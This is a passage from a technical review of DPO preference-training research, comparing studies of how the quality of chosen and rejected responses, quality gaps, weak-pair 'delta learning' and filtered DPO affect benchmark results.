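When the rejected response is always the worst one, improving the chosen response from low to best raises the win rate by 10.7 points on UltraFeedback and 5.7 on Open Assistant 2. When the chosen response is always the best one, changing the rejected response moves the win rate by at most 2.9 points on UltraFeedback and 1.7 on Open Assistant 2.

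Raising the chosen response's quality against a fixed worst response also widens the gap, from 3.6 to 7.6 on UltraFeedback, so the first four rows can't separate the effect of chosen quality from that of the gap. The other rows show that the gap can't explain most of the improvement. Pairing best with low gives a gap of 4.0, close to the 3.6 for low with worst, but a win rate of 34.5 instead of 25.8. Pairing best with high gives the narrowest gap but still has a higher win rate than high with worst.

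On UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and two of the other four benchmarks improve slightly at every step as the rejected response gets worse, although Pan and colleagues say that performance shows no steady trend.

The larger problem is that their conclusion relies heavily on AlpacaEval 2. The next table shows, for UltraFeedback, the difference between the highest and lowest score when only the chosen or only the rejected response changes.

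| Benchmark | Changing the chosen response | Changing the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 10.7 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The quality of the chosen response matters far more than that of the rejected response on AlpacaEval 2, somewhat more on TruthfulQA and MMLU, and about as much on GSM8K and IFEval. Better chosen responses do not always raise scores, since GSM8K and IFEval both dip when the quality of the chosen response goes from low to medium. On Open Assistant 2, every version of DPO lowered IFEval from the SFT model's 74.3. The score fell furthest with low-quality chosen responses, to 66.5, and was 71.4 to 72.7 with the best ones.

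Any preference that the AlpacaEval 2 judge shares with the reward model would exaggerate the effect of the chosen response. The tiers may also partly reflect which model wrote each response.

### Text quality against the quality gap

Pan and colleagues designed a second experiment to separate the quality of the chosen response from how much better it was than the rejected one. They used six datasets built from UltraFeedback, labeled A to F in this report. B combines A's chosen responses with C's rejected ones, and D combines C's chosen responses with F's rejected ones.

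| Dataset | Average score of chosen responses | Quality gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| B | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| C | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| D | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| E | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| F | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

A and E have nearly the same gap between chosen and rejected responses, but A's chosen responses are better and its win rate is 8.7 points higher. C beats F by 7.1 points for the same reason. When the chosen responses are identical, a wider gap adds only 1.4 points (A over B) or 0.8 points (D over C). AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 questions, so differences that small could be noise.

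Pan and colleagues also report that a wider gap raised the win rate by 4.6 points (A over C) and 3.0 points (E over F), and they present these as comparisons at constant chosen quality. But A's chosen responses score 0.58 points higher than C's, and E's score 1.44 points higher than F's. In the equal-gap comparisons, each additional point of chosen quality raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points. At that rate, better chosen responses account for a third to a half of A's lead over C and could account for all of E's lead over F. The comparisons with identical chosen responses are therefore more reliable evidence of the gap's effect.

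B and C have the same rejected responses, and B's chosen responses score only 0.58 points higher, yet B wins by 3.2 points. D gained less than that from a gap over three points wider. B's win supports the case for chosen quality, but the margin is surprisingly large for such a small difference in score, so the two sets of chosen responses may differ in some way the averages don't capture.

### Why the chosen response can matter so much

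DPO can come close to plain imitation. Pan and colleagues prove this in Theorem 4.5 for an online version in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones. Recall that DPO weights each pair by σ(−Δ), where Δ is the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. When Δ is small,

σ(−Δ) ≈ 1/2 − Δ/4

The constant half pushes every chosen response up and every rejected response down equally hard. But the rejected responses are the policy's own samples, and the average of ∇log π over a policy's own samples is zero. The downward pushes therefore cancel on average, and the upward pushes on the chosen responses remain. Those are the updates SFT would make. Part of the −Δ/4 term turns into a KL penalty, which gives

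∇loss ≈ (β/2) · ∇[ SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

The approximation drops another term of the same order as the KL penalty, so the exact form of the penalty is not reliable. The SFT part is accurate early in training. When Δ reaches 2, the approximate weight is zero, while the true weight is 0.12.

To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues compared this form of online DPO with continued SFT on the best responses. With UltraFeedback data, SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 37.6. With Open Assistant 2 data, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0, and the two methods' scores on the other benchmarks differed by less than a point.

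On UltraFeedback, SFT on the best responses, with no rejected responses, scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than three of the four DPO runs that used the same chosen responses. Rejected responses seem to matter more on other benchmarks. DPO with the best responses as chosen and the worst as rejected beat SFT by 5.1 points on TruthfulQA, 3.3 on IFEval and 3.2 on MMLU.

Kim and colleagues give a different reason to want good responses, which is that they speed up learning. They analyse a toy policy that draws a number from a normal distribution instead of producing text. The reward falls with the squared distance between that number and a target. One kind of dataset contains pairs of ordinary samples. In the other kind, one response in each pair is the best of K samples.

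Best-of-K sampling multiplies the Fisher information, a measure of how much information the data carry about the policy's parameters, by about (δ² + 1)/2 when the policy is far from the target and K is large. Here δ is the policy's distance from the target in units of its own standard deviation. At a distance of three standard deviations, a best-of-K pair is about five times as informative as an ordinary pair. Close to the target, it is less informative than an ordinary pair. Online DPO eventually reaches the target with either kind of data, so in this model better text affects only the speed of learning.

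In an experiment with the same Tülu 3 model, Kim and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback's chosen responses with the highest-scoring samples from the reference model. The resulting model beat one trained with DPO on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, with samples from the newly trained model, raised that to 58.6%. These gains are modest and can't be attributed to text quality alone, because the new chosen responses were also on-policy and the second round added training.

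Pan and colleagues also tested on-policy text by taking the best of eight samples from the SFT model for 10% or 20% of the prompts and pairing it with the original chosen response. Whichever scored higher became the chosen response. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5 to about 39 when the original chosen responses were from the best tier, and from 25.8 to between 27.4 and 27.7 when they were weaker. They concluded that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good text but can't make up for poor text.

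The win rate of 25.8 given for the weaker baseline looks like a mistake. The baseline's chosen responses average −4.18, which is the medium tier, but 25.8 is the low tier's win rate. The medium tier's win rate is 26.7, so the true gain is probably one point or less, which makes the paper's conclusion stronger. It is less clear that familiarity caused the larger gain, because some of the new samples may have replaced lower-scoring chosen responses.

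None of these experiments includes RLHF, so they can't show whether weak chosen responses would harm it less than they harm DPO. Training a reward model on each of the seven UltraFeedback pairings and running PPO with each model would test this.

### How bad the rejected response should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' finding about rejected responses. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for each prompt. They selected the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, and those with scores nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven positions allow 21 pairings, and they trained each of the four models on each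 pairing, producing 84 DPO models.

In most cases the best rejected response was the one near μ − 2σ, and Xiao and colleagues call this choice crucial. They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates, again controlled for length:

| Rejected response | Highest response chosen | Response near μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
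| Lowest | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Near μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, the choice of rejected response can change the win rate by more than 20 points. Almost all of that change occurs when the rejected response is either nearly as good as the chosen one or the worst of hundreds. The win rate barely changes when the rejected response scores between μ − 2σ and μ, where μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation.

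Pan and colleagues probably stayed in the flat middle, because their worst response is the lowest of only five. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 400 is about 3 below. Xiao and colleagues finally recommend rejecting the lowest of five random samples and choosing the highest of all samples, which is close to the pairing of best with worst that did so well for Pan and colleagues.

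The two studies also agree about the chosen response. Xiao and colleagues first kept the lowest-scoring of five samples as the rejected response and picked the chosen one from a pool that grew from 5 to 200 samples. All four models improved as the pool grew, except that one dropped slightly at the last step. When they instead took both the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from the growing pool, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 45.2 with 5 samples to 42.0 with 400.

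They used a β of 0.01 for this model, a tenth of Pan and colleagues' value. The lower β let the policy move further from the reference model, which may have exaggerated the harm from badly chosen pairs.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the very worst responses make bad training data because a huge difference in reward saturates the loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model's scores don't appear in the DPO loss. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) describes a more plausible route. A trivially bad response is easy to tell apart from a good one, so the chosen response's implicit reward quickly exceeds the rejected response's, and the pair's weight shrinks. The policy may then have learned to avoid broken text without learning much about writing well. This fits Xiao and colleagues' training curves, in which pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring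 responses had the lowest loss but not the best win rate.

Lee and colleagues improved the pairs by rewriting unclear prompts. On Llama-3-8B, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 11.9 to 18.8. Clearer prompts tend to improve both the best and the worst responses a model writes, so the gain can't be credited to better rejected responses alone.

DPO does poorly on pairs of responses that are very close in quality, even when the text is good. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The win rate fell as the gap narrowed. Differences in the quality of the chosen responses may explain some of this, since a wide gap on a bounded rating scale requires a highly rated chosen response. But adding SFT on the chosen responses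 from the closest pairs improved the model. Evidently those responses were worth learning from and the problem was DPO's comparison, perhaps because similar responses can cause likelihood displacement.

### Rejected responses that are equally wrong

A reward score may also fail to measure what makes a rejected response useful. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming and mathematics. They first fine-tuned each model on correct answers from a stronger model. For DPO, they kept the same correct chosen responses and changed only the source of the rejected responses, which were all wrong.

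At every model size, wrong answers from a smaller model worked better as rejected responses than the model's own wrong answers. For the 14-billion-parameter model, using wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model instead of its own raised the success rate by 3.1 points on programming and 1.9 on mathematics. These gains are about as large as the effect of the rejected response in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, even though every rejected answer here failed the same kind of check.

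With gibberish of the same length in place of the rejected programs, DPO did about as well as continued SFT on the chosen ones, except at 7 billion parameters, where it did better. So DPO again behaved much like imitation when the rejected text was uninformative. Real programs that answered a different prompt worked better than gibberish at every model size, even with their tokens shuffled. Part of the benefit must therefore come from very general features of code rather than from the specific mistake.

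Cai and colleagues think the model's own errors are too close to outputs to which it already assigns high probability. A near miss shares most of its features with the correct answer, which leaves DPO little to contrast. To test this, they generated eight candidates per prompt with each source and varied which candidate they used from the same source. Candidates to which the reference model assigned lower probability worked better for every source. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, the success rate was 63.1% for lower-probability candidates and 61.9% for higher-probability ones, even though the selected programs passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths.

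Rejected responses from another model can be a better choice than on-policy ones, at least on tasks with a definite right answer and a chosen response that is always correct. This qualifies the usual preference for on-policy data.

### An ideal distribution for rejected responses

Some preference-training methods aim for the largest possible contrast between the two responses, and others for small, precise differences. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, tried to settle the dispute by working backwards from the policy one wants. If the chosen responses come from the reference model and π* is the target policy, the rejected responses should follow

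p⁻(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [ π₀(y|x) / π*(y|x) ]^β

The same result follows from Pan and colleagues' formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, if one sets p⁺ equal to π₀ and solves for p⁻.

At β = 0.1, the formula implies that the ideal rejected responses are close to ordinary samples from the reference model, only slightly worse on average. Suppose the target policy makes one response 100 times as likely as before and leaves another unchanged. The ratio of the first response to the second should then be only 37% lower among the rejected responses than in the reference model's output, because 100^−0.1 is about 0.63.

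This seems to favour small differences, but the guarantee assumes unlimited data. With a few thousand pairs, noise would hide such a slight tilt, so a wider gap may work better. The formula is also hard to use directly because it contains the target policy that training is supposed to find. Won and colleagues could test the theory in a simulation because they set the target themselves, and DPO came closer to that target than four rival methods did.

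They also examine which responses training has to make more likely, using the ratio π*/π₀ scaled to sum to one. If this distribution is spread over many responses, learning it flattens the policy, which they offer as another explanation for likelihood displacement. In their experiments, spread-out changes seemed to suit general instruction following, while concentrated ones seemed to suit knowledge questions. If that holds more widely, no single way of choosing pairs will be best for both AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU.

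If the chosen responses come from some other distribution p⁺, the algebra gives an ideal rejected distribution of p⁺ multiplied by the same factor, [π₀/π*]^β. So in theory, even mostly weak chosen responses could lead to a strong policy if the rejected ones are worse in the way this factor specifies. This fits the delta learning results of Geng and colleagues, who improved a stronger model by training it on pairs of weak responses.

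## Training on pairs in which both responses are weak

DPO can make a model better than both responses in a pair. In the clearest demonstration, Geng and colleagues treated answers with more bold headings as better. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer, and trained it on answers with a fixed number of headings.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Headings the model then wrote |
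|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings lowered the model's heading count to 4.4. DPO on pairs that favored three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The last two rows show that DPO doesn't always raise the count, since pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it and reversed pairs lowered it.

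No training pair contained an answer with 81 headings, so the experiment also contradicts a literal reading of the theorem that DPO leaves unseen responses unchanged. The model learned to use more headings, and because the pairs didn't indicate an upper limit, it went beyond the training examples to a number few readers would want.

Geng and colleagues call the quality gap between the two responses the delta. Their delta learning hypothesis is that DPO on some natural preference pairs makes a model better than the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the model already writes and SFT on it would therefore at best do no good. The hypothesis doesn't imply that every pair of weak responses will help.

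### From headings to general quality

To test the hypothesis on ordinary text, the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and answers from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family as the rejected ones. No chosen response was therefore better than what the model could already write. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3 with DPO and fell to 62.7 with SFT on its own answers. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 could easily be noise, although all three changes are in the predicted direction.

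The main experiment was much larger. It started with Tülu 3 8B after SFT, the same model that Pan and colleagues used, and kept the roughly 265,000 distinct prompts from the original Tülu 3 preference data. One small model wrote every chosen response, and a smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. No judge checked the labels, which saved about $10,000 in GPT-4o annotation. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

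The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. DPO raised this average to 63.4 with responses from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. DPO on the original data, which was built with much stronger models, raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o rated the original chosen responses 4.44 out of 5 on average and the Qwen 2.5 3B responses 3.98.

The result held with a different starting model and a different source of labels. DPO on response pairs from the same two Qwen models raised OLMo 2 7B's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for DPO on OLMo 2's original preference data. GPT-4o chose the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs, and Tülu averaged 62.9 after DPO on GPT-4o's labels, compared with 63.4 when the larger model's response was always labeled as better.

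### How weak the chosen responses were

Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the starting model on average (57.5 against 57.2), but far better at some tasks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 against the starting model's 31.2. The "weak" responses could therefore have taught the model some mathematics by example. One way to check this is to split the 11 benchmarks by whether the model that wrote the chosen responses outscored the starting model.

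| Chosen over rejected | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO | Mean gain where that model was stronger | Mean gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 8.7 (1 benchmark) | 1.4 (10 benchmarks) |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 8.4 (4 benchmarks) | 1.3 (7 benchmarks) |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 8.1 (7 benchmarks) | 2.6 (4 benchmarks) |

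Most of the improvement came on benchmarks where the chosen responses had a stronger author. This check does not refute the hypothesis, but the gains that clearly support it are closer to one to three points than to six.

The split may be too harsh, because some benchmarks are easier to improve. The original Tülu 3 data also produced its largest gains on AlpacaEval 2, MATH and TruthfulQA. After training on the Qwen 3B pairs, the model scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, which imitation can't explain because Qwen 3B itself scores 17.8. Imitation also can't explain the gain on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Llama 3B scores 75.7 and the starting model 76.0, yet DPO on the Llama pairs raised the score to 81.5, while SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 70.3.

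### How large a gap, and how good a chosen response

To find out what makes a weak pair useful, Geng and colleagues built one dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always supplied the chosen response. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The gap for each dataset is the difference between the two models' average scores.

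Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. The main exception was the data with Qwen 1.5B responses as chosen and Qwen 0.5B responses as rejected, which helped less than expected from its gap. Qwen 1.5B scored 11.4 points below the starting model on average, but DPO on this data still gained 2.1 points.

In DPO, the quality of the chosen responses mattered up to roughly the starting model's own level and little beyond it. This comparison used the best dataset for each model that wrote chosen responses, which favours larger models because the 72B model could be paired with six other models and the 1.5B model with only one. The levelling-off is more convincing given that advantage. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and it kept improving as that model got stronger. Still,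 SFT on the 72B model's responses gained less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model, perhaps because Tülu had already been through SFT on strong data.

The two datasets that paired the 72B model's responses with the 32B or the 14B model's made the model being trained worse. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model writes, because DPO then makes good text less likely.

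Label accuracy may also explain part of the apparent effect of the gap between models. When the average gap is small, the smaller model often writes the better response, which makes the label wrong. In these 21 datasets, narrower gaps therefore come with less accurate labels. Relabelling the 72B-over-32B pairs with a judge would help separate the two effects.

The chosen responses can also come from the model that is worse in some respect. Qwen 3B, which wrote the chosen responses in the Qwen pairs, is easier to talk into unsafe answers than Qwen 1.5B, which wrote the rejected ones (they averaged 57.6 and 71.1 on three tests of resistance). After DPO on these pairs, Tülu's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The difference between the Qwen models can't fully explain the drop, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pairs, where the chosen responses came from the more resistant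 model. It fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data, and Geng and colleagues think the prompts the datasets share may be partly responsible.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input x is a random vector with d independent, normally distributed coordinates. Its correct label is 1 if x is within 90° of a true direction θ*, and 0 otherwise. A model is also a direction and labels inputs by the same rule, so it mislabels x when x is within 90° of only one of the two directions. If the angle between the model and θ* is α degrees, the model's accuracy is 1 − α/180.

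Two teachers label every input, and the student trains to prefer the better teacher's label y⁺ over the worse teacher's label y⁻. The loss is

−[ log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x) ]

and one step of gradient descent moves the student in the direction (y⁺ − y⁻) · x. If the teachers agree, nothing happens. Averaged over all inputs, the step points along θ⁺ − θ⁻, the difference between the teachers' directions when both have length one.

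Write c₀, c⁺ and c⁻ for the cosines of the student's and the teachers' angles to θ*. The better teacher has the larger cosine, so the difference θ⁺ − θ⁻ always has a positive component, c⁺ − c⁻, along the true direction. This holds even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. With e₀, e⁺ and e⁻ for the parts of the three unit vectors at right angles to θ*, the student starts to improve if

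(c⁺ − c⁻)(1 − c₀²) − c₀ · [ e₀ · (e⁺ − e⁻) ] > 0

The first term is the useful signal. The second is harmful when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's, but it is usually small because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such teacher pairs help when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

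The proof guarantees that the student improves but gives little indication of how much, and the same geometry suggests that the improvement may be tiny. If the errors in this example are exactly at right angles, the best stopping point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Stopping early is essential because training much longer turns the student towards θ⁺ − θ⁻ itself, which is only about 57% accurate, worse than either teacher.

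Language models gained far more than this. One possible reason is that two Qwen models probably share many errors, which cancel in the difference between them. The example and the result that most teacher pairs help both treat the teachers' errors as unrelated. The loss is also simpler than DPO's, with no reference model and no weight that shrinks once the student has learned a pair.

### Can chosen quality still dominate?

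Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response matters most and concluded that it limits what DPO can achieve. Geng and colleagues, however, found that training on weak chosen responses can work as well as training on strong ones. The two studies started from the same model but differed in several other ways.

| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 5, with most weight on AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11, including the same 5 |
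| Source of chosen responses | Several models, sorted for each prompt | One model per dataset |
| Labels | Always agree with a reward model | The larger model always wins |
| Measure of quality | Reward model score | GPT-4o score from 1 to 5 |

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the disagreement. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, Geng and colleagues' results also vary a lot with the source of the chosen responses, from 15.8 with Qwen 1.5B to 24.9 with Llama 3B and 36.1 with Qwen 3B. Averaging over 11 benchmarks shrinks such differences. Likewise, averaging Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback results over their five benchmarks reduces the effect of the chosen response to 4.4 points and that of the rejected response to 2.3. But the benchmarks can't explain all of the disagreement, because on those same five, Tülu averages 65.0 after DPO on the Qwen 3B pairs and 64.7 after DPO on the original data.

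The range of quality among the chosen responses could explain more. If Pan and colleagues' lower tiers were worse than the starting model's own answers, the results of both studies would imply that better chosen responses help. Scoring the starting model's answers with their reward model would show whether they were. Even their weakest pairs were useful. DPO on pairs with a low-tier response chosen over one of the worst raised the five-benchmark average by 5.3 points, more than half of the 9.7 points gained with the best responses.

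Pan and colleagues may have seen little effect of the gap because all their gaps were wide enough. The narrowest average gap in the UltraFeedback experiments was 1.3 points of reward, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that the chosen response wins about 79% of the time. That is close to GPT-4o's 80.5% agreement with the labels on the Qwen 3B pairs, whose gap was already past the point where gains level off.

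The gain at the top of the quality range remains unexplained. Moving from high-tier to best-tier chosen responses still added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, whereas Geng and colleagues saw little benefit from replacing a 3B model's responses with a 72B model's. The best tier may contain more text from a model whose style the judge scores highly, or the high tier may still be below the starting model's level. Picking the best of several models' responses to each prompt may also supply something that a single strong model does not. The published results can't show which explanation is right, because the two studies score quality on different scales.

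Neither study trained a model with RLHF. Geng and colleagues did try SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, and training with it on the Qwen 3B pairs produced a gain of 5.2 points. Their results weaken the argument that poor chosen responses must limit DPO, but RLHF might have improved the model as much or more with the same pairs.

### Use in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers soon used delta learning for preference tuning in a released model. The technical report *Olmo 3* describes how they paired responses that no longer gave a useful training signal by themselves with even worse ones. They then used DPO on these pairs to improve the model's reasoning beyond what SFT had achieved. Geng and Lambert (2026) later used delta learning as their example in *Research in the Wild*, a talk on bringing academic work to open models.

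This is good evidence that the developers found a wide gap useful, but weaker evidence about poor text, because the chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model, more than ten times the size of the one behind the best weak dataset in the 2025 experiments. The method also did not replace judged data. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), the Olmo 3 developers found that the two kinds of pairs complement each other. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, has published the individual chosen and rejected responses, so outsiders can examine the gaps.

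### Later tests

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues at Capital One, 2026) found that weak pairs also work for mathematical reasoning. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on two kinds of pairs. In the weak pairs, the chosen solution came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 3-billion-parameter model, with no check of the answers. In the strong pairs, both solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, and the chosen one was correct while the rejected one was not. DPO improved the model about equally with either kind. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions also improved it, but SFT on the chosen solutions from the weak pairs made it worse.

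The team then kept the 3B model's rejected solutions and took the chosen ones from increasingly strong models. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on science and programming, which weren't in the training data, kept rising. Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to the wider quality gap between chosen and rejected solutions. But the rejected solutions stayed the same, so the gap widened only because the chosen ones improved. The result therefore supports Pan and colleagues' explanation equally well.

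One of their results doesn't fit either explanation well. When all solutions came from a single 4-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the mathematics average from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0 regardless of which answers were right, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. But that would explain the gain from reversed pairs only if the wrong answers often had better reasoning. Some of the gain may have come from DPO training on this kind of text regardless of the labels.

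In October 2026, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and replaced the responses with unjudged pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. They trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. The judged data raised the benchmark average of all six, by a mean of 2.2 points. The unjudged pairs lowered it for three of them, with a mean change of −0.4 points across all six. Across five different generator pairs and four of these models, the judged data gave better results in 18 of 20 comparisons, and both exceptions involved Mistral 7B.

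Curci and colleagues blame differences in style. If one model always writes the chosen responses, any habit that is more common in that model helps to predict the label. For a habit that appears in a share p⁺ of the chosen responses and p⁻ of the rejected ones, a guess based on it alone is right with probability

1/2 + |p⁺ − p⁻| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, picks the larger model's answer in 75% of pairs. More pairs from the same two models don't help, because they have the same difference in formatting. When many models generate the answers, one model's habit appears in both chosen and rejected answers, so it is a weaker clue to which answer was chosen.

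Their measurements are consistent with this explanation. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting information could almost always distinguish chosen from rejected responses for one generator pair, and did well for another. During DPO, models learned to rank the single-pair data more accurately than the judged data, but without a matching gain on benchmarks. The earlier bold-headings experiment showed that DPO can greatly amplify a small difference in style.

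None of this proves that style caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues tested this indirectly by drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge. The average gain rose for three of the four trained models, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B, but stayed well below the gain from judged data. Most of the improvement was on IFEval, one of the benchmarks they had used to rank the nine models. Without IFEval, the larger pool did better than the single pairs for two models and worse for the other two.

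The conflict with the 2025 results is sharpest for OLMo 2. Geng and colleagues found that training the 7-billion-parameter version on weak pairs worked as well as training it on the judged data. When Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version, weak pairs lowered its average score by 0.1 points, while the judged data raised it by 4.8. Model size could matter, as could the choice of generators, since Curci and colleagues didn't use the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best.

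Runaway text is another possible explanation. In the 2025 data, the rejected responses were longer on average than the chosen ones, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues removed responses that hit the limit, and the chosen response was longer in about 82% of their Qwen3 pairs. Some of the benefit of the earlier pairs may have come from learning not to ramble, a lesson missing from the later data. Training on the 2025 pairs with the runaway responses removed would test this.

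## Removing poor responses from the data

Geng and colleagues found a use for weak pairs, but Morimura and colleagues at CyberAgent reasoned from their own experiment that if weak chosen responses hold DPO back, removing them should help. Their method, filtered DPO (fDPO), beat ordinary DPO in their tests. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better text, because the filter changes other things too. The same problem affects a well-known attempt to clean HH-RLHF, which probably changed far more labels than texts.

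### How filtered DPO works

fDPO starts with an SFT model and a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that DPO will use. Each pass through the data then has four steps:

1. The current policy writes one answer to every prompt.
2. The reward model scores this answer and the pair's chosen response.
3. If the policy's answer scores higher, the method drops the pair permanently.
4. The policy trains on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO.

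The policy's own answers are used only for comparison, and the policy never trains on them. The rejected response doesn't affect whether a pair is kept. A pair whose chosen response is "Boil it for a few minutes" is therefore kept while the policy writes "Boil it." and removed once the policy writes the six-minute answer.

For the mix dataset, we can estimate which pairs the first filter should remove, because the policy is still the SFT model that wrote all the responses. In the low half, the chosen response is the better of two samples, so a new sample beats it one time in three. In the high half, it is the best of 16, so a new sample beats it one time in 17. With a perfectly accurate reward model, the filter would remove about 20% of the pairs, and 85% of those would come from the low half.

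Later filters are stricter, partly because the policy improves and partly because each filter compares the chosen response in every surviving pair with a new answer from the policy. A chosen response that beats 90% of the policy's answers has a 43% chance of surviving eight filters, even if the policy never improves. In the experiments, the number of remaining pairs fell roughly exponentially.

The filter also missed a growing share of the pairs it should have removed, because the reward model makes the same errors on every pass. The chosen responses it overrates are never removed, so they make up more and more of the remaining data. The proportion of removals that were correct stayed about constant.

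Morimura and colleagues also tried dropping a pair only if the policy's answer scored higher by some margin. This made the removals more accurate but left more weak pairs in the data, and larger margins generally led to worse models. The best margin was zero, which suggests that keeping a weak pair did more harm than removing a good one.

### Results on mixed data

With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 160-million-parameter reward model, fDPO on the mix dataset did about as well as ordinary DPO on the high dataset. A 160-million-parameter policy benefited similarly. Filtering also improved the smaller policy's results on the low dataset by 4.1% (standard error 1.9%), although the pairs in that dataset were all built in the same way.

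A more realistic test used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the Anthropic-HH prompts. The original responses made up a quarter of one version of the data and half of the other, and the SFT model wrote the rest. The gold reward model rated the original responses higher on average than the SFT model's. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Test | Original responses in the data | DPO | fDPO |
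|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 25% | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness | 50% | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Harmlessness | 25% | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| Harmlessness | 50% | 85.6% | 95.5% |

If fDPO works by removing weak text, it should help more when the data contains more of it. It did for helpfulness, where the gain was 8.5 points with 25% original responses and 2.7 with 50%. For harmlessness, the gain was larger when there was less weak text, at 5.3 points with 25% original responses and 9.9 with 50%. Each figure averages only three runs, so both trends are uncertain.

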